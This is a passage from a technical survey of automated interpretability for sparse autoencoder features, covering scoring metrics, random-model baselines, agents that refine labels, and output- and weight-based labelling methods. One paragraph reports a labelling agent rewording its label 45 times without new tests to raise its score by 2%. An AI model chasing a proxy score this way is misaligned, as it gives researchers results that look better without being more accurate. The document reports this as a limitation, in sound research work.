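Here r_w measures how well the scorer predicts the differences between tokens within an excerpt, and r_b measures how well it predicts the excerpts' average activations. η and η̂ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, lies between excerpts. A scorer that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first part is zero and the score is r_b · η, which can reach η even though the scorer doesn't distinguish between tokens within an excerpt.

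On 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity only on those five scored 0.227. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it never saw the order of the excerpts. But when the strongest excerpts are mixed with others, a scorer can still earn a respectable correlation by recognising the right kind of excerpt. Reporting r_w separately shows whether it can also find the right tokens.

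### Good scores on models that have learned nothing

Even when an SAE's labels deserve their average score, that score may not show that the SAE has found concepts the model learned, though researchers often cite it as evidence of this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models with random weights.

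The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In others they randomized everything except the trained token embeddings (the initial list of numbers for each token), or used the model as it was before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got different numbers each time. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

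In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models, and Anthropic had earlier found that scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models. The result depends on the model, but a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything learned in training.

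The labels on the random models may well have been accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens and found that features of random models tended to fire on one token or a few. A random model still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and an SAE can pick that pattern out. "The word 'river'" is then an easy and correct label. Activation spread over more tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. The fuzzing score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how well a label predicts the feature, however trivial the feature is.

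Paulo and colleagues also labelled the features of an untrained SAE on a trained model. The median fuzzing score was 0.55 and the median detection score was 0.54, close to the 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. Features with no recognisable pattern therefore do get low scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, with an SAE that has some parts frozen at random values and the rest trained normally. A fully trained SAE should beat this baseline by a wide margin if the score shows that features are meaningful. The paper applies the test to interpretability scores, reconstruction, and two measures of how useful the features are for finding and editing concepts. It also tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.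 A good reconstruction score, which papers also routinely report, can therefore be as misleading as a good label score.

### How far the scores agree with people

The main defence of routine scores is that they agree reasonably well with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described particular excerpts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). Each label was rated on at least five excerpts. The rank correlations with the automatic scores were:

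| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text of an activating excerpt. The first three correlations are high enough to separate clearly good labels from clearly bad ones, but too low to choose between two labels with similar scores. Like the tests, the ratings can also miss that a label is too broad. A person who reads "don't stop" and the label "the word 'stop'" could reasonably give the label full marks, because nothing in that excerpt shows that it is too broad. So a score's agreement with these ratings isn't evidence that it detects low precision.

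A label can also score well on one method and badly on another, and the difference can be informative. Across 800 labels, fuzzing and simulation scores had a correlation of 0.75, but detection and simulation scores had a correlation of only 0.44. One label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it was too vague about the context. Another, about web addresses containing search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation because the scorer could recognise the addresses but not identify which part of each one activated the feature.

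A label may also score low because no short description fits the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test for this without using a label. They show a person or a language model four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features of a small model, people averaged 64%, and 78% when the activating excerpts came from the strongest decile of activations. The features' scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with their scores from people at 0.83.

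If a feature does well on this test but its label scores badly, a better label probably exists. If both scores are low, rewriting the label is less likely to help. Fuzzing scores matched the human results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.77), and detection scores less closely (0.48). But the odd one out is a text that activates some other feature, so it is usually an easy negative too, and people could pass this test on the "don't stop" feature without noticing that "don't" matters.

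### What to ask about a reported score

Suppose a label comes with a detection score of 0.80 and no other details. The original label in the first table would earn that score, and so would one with no false matches at all. Answers to a few questions would help tell them apart:

1. What were the separate success rates on activating and non-activating texts, and how often does the feature fire? With these, a reader can use the formula above to estimate precision, or at least see how uncertain it is.
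2. How did the researchers choose the non-activating texts? If they chose them at random, the score can't rule out a label that is much too broad. A dozen close negatives, written by hand in a few minutes, would be a better check.
3. How does accuracy change from the strongest decile to the weakest? A steep fall suggests that the label describes only the top examples.
4. Had the explainer already seen any of the test texts?
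5. What does another feature's label score on the same items, and what is the best score from a rule that uses no label? The label's own score matters only as far as it exceeds both.
6. Did anyone use the score to choose the label? If an agent rewrote the label 20 times and kept the version with the highest score, that version needs a test on new texts.
7. Is the score meant as evidence about the label or about the SAE? If it is about the SAE, the researchers should also report what the same procedure scores on a model with random weights.

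## Improving a label with counterexamples, experiments and output effects

When a label fails a check, the excerpts used to write it may not contain the evidence for a better one. Close negatives can expose a fault, and a label with several parts can include a second meaning, but someone still has to work out the right description. Researchers have tried letting the explainer run experiments, showing it how the unit affects the model's output, and reading the model's weights or internal states directly.

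### An agent that tests its own labels

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as explainer, to label the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They judged each label by five criteria: it had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two brief sentences, hold up on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

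| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a paragraph-break pattern |
| Describes inputs when the output effect matters more | 7 | A label that missed how the feature anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list of weekdays and times, for a feature about the timing of formal events |

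The 38% failure rate depends on the criteria. Delphi doesn't show its explainer any output effects, so seven of the failures come from a requirement the explainer had no way to meet. Without those seven, the rate is 24%. Both figures come from one layer of one model, and with 50 features the margin of error on the 38% is about plus or minus 13 points.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools to address these faults. It can sample excerpts from the feature's whole activation range, find similar texts that don't activate the feature, look up the tokens that the feature promotes, and strengthen or suppress the feature while the model writes. It can also score a draft label and save notes, because early versions left useful discoveries out of the final label.

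The most useful tool lets the agent test a guess on new text. The agent writes texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ only in the suspected element, and texts designed to break the current label. For one feature, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough. These sentences didn't activate the feature, which turned out to respond to recorded evidence.

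These experiments corrected some labels. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns about television. The agent also wasted much of its effort. On another feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times without running another test, trying to raise its score by 2%. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It rarely strengthened or suppressed features, because learning about output effects didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

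The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 per million features, or $0.0002 each, so the agent was roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times as expensive, although the two projects used different explainers.

### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi and the agent with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. These researchers used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model, and wrote their labels to satisfy the five criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the labels.

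| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent didn't beat Delphi even though it could check its score while it worked. The experts did far worse on detection and fuzzing, but almost as well on the embedding score, which compares the meaning of a label with that of the excerpts.

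Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for a scorer to apply. One feature strongly supports this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. The expert's label covers everything Delphi's does, so a scorer that applied it correctly could lose points only on inactive texts containing "thus far" or "to date". If the inactive texts were random, few would contain either phrase, so most of the drop must come from the scorer misapplying the label.

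Another case is harder to explain this way. An expert described a feature as firing on grammatical words in nonstandard uses, and the label scored 30.5% on detection. A scorer that couldn't use the label should still get about half of a balanced test right, so this score suggests that the label made the scorer pick the wrong texts. Yet Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

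The other possible explanation is that many features have no clean description, because the SAE has split one concept between features or merged unrelated concepts. Scores did fall as features spread their activation over more tokens. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for the five where no token accounted for a tenth. But a feature that represents a concept would also spread its activation over many tokens, and a scorer may find abstract labels harder to apply, so the pattern fits both explanations. The groups are also very small.

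Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling. The experts' low scores can't establish one, because a bad match between the labels and the scorer would also produce low scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so Delphi's 83.8% isn't a firm limit either. Some of the script's gain may have been luck, because it chose labels by the same kind of score it then reported.

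A few experiments could separate the explanations. The easiest is to reword an expert's label as a plain rule, such as "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'", and score it again with a more capable scorer. If the score recovers, the feature was describable and the problem was how the scorer applied the label. In a more thorough test, people who hadn't seen the activations would use each label to sort texts, including weak activations and close negatives. If the experts' labels worked best, the problem would be the automatic scoring. If people couldn't sort the texts with any label, and couldn't pick the odd one out without a label either, the feature probably has no clean description.

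People can write labels that score well. In the comparison of explainers by Paulo and colleagues, a person's labels had a median simulation score of 0.36, against 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the labels from Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts probably scored low because of the kind of label the criteria required. But the experts wrote their labels to fit criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had written, so calling those labels better is partly circular. An independent judge would need to confirm that they are better, using more than 27 features.

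### A cheaper agent and its win rate

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report better results at much lower cost in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). Their agent starts with an ordinary label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the label up to four times. It then ranks the original label and the revisions by their average position on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. This took 13 calls to GPT-4o mini and cost $0.0061 per feature, about 30 times the cost of a single attempt.

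| Explainer | Features | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on the first attempt, but they compared one original label with four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With Gemini, a revision ranked first almost exactly that often. With Claude, a revision ranked first for 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than any single revision did.

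These results don't prove that revision is useless, because the revisions are often similar. If all four were identical, they would come first only half the time by chance, and 79% would be a real gain. A clearer test would compare only the last revision with the original, on texts not used in the revising.

The version of fuzzing used in the ranking also favours vague labels. It marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and credits the label if the scorer judges that those tokens explain the activation. Given an exact label, the scorer should usually judge that they don't, so the label gets no credit.

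Individual revisions can still be clear improvements. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was informal French, which anyone can confirm from the excerpts. An agent at this price is a reasonable way to produce candidate labels, provided that someone tests the chosen label separately.

### Labels from a unit's effect on the output

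More experiments on inputs won't help much if the inputs that activate a feature have no simple pattern. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label each feature from the tokens it makes more or less likely.

Their simpler method, VocabProj, starts with v, the direction that an active feature adds to the model's internal state. It applies the matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token:

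w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The largest entries in w belong to the tokens the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest belong to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. The projection requires only one matrix multiplication and no corpus.

The other method, TokenChange, runs 32 short random prompts through the model with and without the feature strengthened, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike VocabProj, it accounts for the effects of later layers.

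The tokens a feature promotes can show what a label based on its strongest excerpts leaves out. One feature's strongest excerpts are about bidding and competition, while the tokens it promotes are forms of the word "war". The feature seems to help produce phrases such as "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war", which would not be clear from the excerpts or the tokens alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the subject model wrote one set of texts with the feature strengthened and one with each of two random features strengthened. Gemini then had to pick the set that matched the label, which it would get right 33% of the time by guessing. Each cell shows the share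 of labels that passed the input test, followed by the share that passed the output test.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma 2 2B SAE, main state | Gemma 2 2B SAE, feed-forward blocks | Llama 3.1 8B SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | 57% / 49% | 50% / 35% | 30% / 72% | 86% / 37% |
| VocabProj | 50% / 57% | 21% / 37% | 18% / 64% | 71% / 46% |
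| TokenChange | 45% / 55% | 22% / 40% | 21% / 72% | 74% / 44% |
| All three in one prompt | 67% / 65% | 56% / 49% | 36% / 71% | 86% / 42% |
| Three finished labels joined together | 58% / 67% | 32% / 50% | 29% / 75% | 85% / 45% |

Labels from excerpts did better on the input test in every case, and labels from output tokens usually did better on the output test. The exception was the Llama SAE, where excerpt labels matched TokenChange and beat VocabProj on the output test. Combining all the evidence helped most for SAE features in Gemma's main internal state, where it raised pass rates by 10 points on the input test and 16 on the output test. For Llama's neurons, it made almost no difference on the input test and added only 5 points on the output test.

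The gain on inputs is weaker evidence than the gain on outputs. A label can pass the input test if only one of five sentences strongly activates the feature, so a long, broad label has more chances to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions benefit in this way. The test therefore can't show that the combined labels are more precise.

### Scoring a label by intervention

Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening the feature makes the model write words about reputation, but its activating inputs have no simple description, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.60. They devised an "intervention score" for labels of such features:

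S = average of [log p(label | text written with the feature strengthened) − log p(label | text written normally)]

Here p is the probability a scorer gives the label's words after reading the text. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the pair of texts contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word, an output that is easy to label, so scores are comparable only between interventions of the same strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount.

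A small Llama model wrote these labels from ten prompts, each ending at the first token where the feature fired, and the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention. The labels scored higher than both shuffled labels and labels for a random SAE's features. In layer 32, intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with the fuzzing scores of the same features' ordinary labels, so features with harder-to-describe inputs had, on average, slightly easier-to-describe effects. A poor detection score is therefore a good reason to look at the promoted tokens before rewriting an input label again. Looking at them is less useful in early layers, where intervention scores were low for nearly all features.

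### When input and output descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared excerpt labels with VocabProj labels by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both of their tests.

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
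| They have no clear relation | 13% |

The text that activates a feature is likely to differ from the text it promotes when the feature helps the model choose its next words, because the text just before a phrase need not resemble the phrase. *Circuit Insights* describes a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B that activates on "on" and on certain verbs. Its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label about prepositions and verbs would describe the feature's inputs correctly but omit this effect.

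A feature's layer often indicates whether a description based on its input or its output will be clearer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared SAE features with the tables a model uses to read input tokens and score output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate tables, many features in early layers align with particular input tokens, and many in late layers align with particular output tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses one table for both, the two comparisons give similar results.

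Detecting a subject in text requires the input description, while steering the model requires the output description. If the two differ, the label should include both and mark which is which.

Output labels don't depend on which excerpts a corpus contains, but they still rely on selection by strength. The explainer receives only the most affected tokens instead of only the strongest excerpts, so it can miss weaker effects on other words. The method also works poorly for features that single tokens can't express, such as one that tracks position in a text.

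Token lists can at least help find inputs that a corpus missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing, and activated 576 of them with prompts built from output labels and token lists. The lists were much more useful than the labels here, since only 70 features responded to a sentence written from a label, while 423 responded to a prompt with just one ordinary token.

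### Labels from the model's weights

*Circuit Insights* goes further and labels some features without using excerpts or an explainer at all. Its WeightLens method works on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of a feed-forward block:

1. Compare the direction that activates the feature with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keep tokens whose match is unusually strong.
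2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their labels.
3. Run each candidate token through the model, and discard any that doesn't activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word. The result is the label, with the option of adding tokens that the feature promotes.

The third step prevents a common mistake, where an explainer shown excerpts might label a feature "the word 'stop'" even though it fires on "stop" only after "don't". That feature won't fire on "stop" alone, so WeightLens gives it no label. But the step also leaves many features unlabeled. WeightLens produced labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The features it couldn't label also tended to have poor labels on Neuronpedia, so the method mostly covers features that were already easier to describe.

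On the measures from *FADE*, WeightLens labels generally had higher clarity and responsiveness than labels written from strong activations, but lower purity. This means the tokens in a label do activate the feature, but the feature also fires on text that the label doesn't cover. The method removes the influence of the corpus and of the explainer's preference for familiar themes, but adds a bias towards single words.

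A companion method, CircuitLens, handles features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation, hides the rest, and groups excerpts that activate the feature by similar routes. One feature's excerpts had no obvious common theme until this step showed that each one referred back to something, with words such as "this" or "the former". CircuitLens still needs a corpus and an explainer, and its labels scored best with a large corpus and the strongest excerpts, so the original selection problem remains.

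Liu and Deng used weights to estimate how many features have a token-level meaning. For each feature, they took the ten tokens it most promotes and checked whether the tokens had similar spellings, whether they had similar vectors, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features passed all three checks in two sizes of Gemma 2. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Llama 3 70B's judgments of the token lists, made without access to the results, closely matched the classification.

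They also took the features that had passed and removed each one on the prompts that activated it most. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, this typically changed the score of the token the feature most promotes by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. The weights therefore correctly predict an effect on the output, at least when the feature is strongly active.

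Some features have a role that neither excerpts nor token lists would reveal. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing these features typically changed the targeted attention at least nine times as much as removing matched features did. A label like "legal text" could describe where one of these features fires but leave out its main effect on the computation.

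### Explainers that read internal states

An explainer can also learn to describe a feature from its direction alone, without any excerpts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* inserts the direction into the explainer's prompt as if it were a token, then trains the explainer to produce the feature's label.

A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to label features of Llama 3.1 8B had an average simulation score of 0.45 on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. Neuronpedia's labels for those features scored 0.43. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 0.34, so the explainer had learned to do more than reuse labels. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did no better as an explainer, scoring 0.45 if the researchers first aligned its internal states with those of the smaller model and 0.40 if they didn't.

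However, the explainer learned from Neuronpedia's labels, which came largely from strong activations. It can therefore repeat their omissions and common phrases without seeing an excerpt. The scorer also learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to descriptions written in the same style. The paper recommends checking such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

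Better training labels might reduce this inherited bias, and the explainer doesn't need many. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the training set, it reached 80% of its final simulation score. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne report, an agent could label that many features for roughly $400 to $1,700 per layer. This would help only if the agent's labels were better than the ones they replaced, and the 27-feature comparison didn't show that they were.

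Other tools translate the model's whole internal state at one token into a passage of text. A small experiment in 2026 used one to label 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the tool translated the model's state at the peak of each of the five strongest excerpts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label from the translations. These labels scored about the same as labels written from the excerpts, but both were close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the experiment can't show whether translations are a good substitute. The method still starts from the five strongest activations, and each translation describes everything in the model's state, not just the feature.

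Neuronpedia has tried labeling features without excerpts, by giving a feature's direction straight to a natural language autoencoder, a tool Anthropic released that translates a model's internal states into text. This costs less than showing excerpts to an explainer, and it avoids selecting examples by activation strength. But natural language autoencoders learn to describe whole internal states, not the directions of single features, so these labels are speculative.
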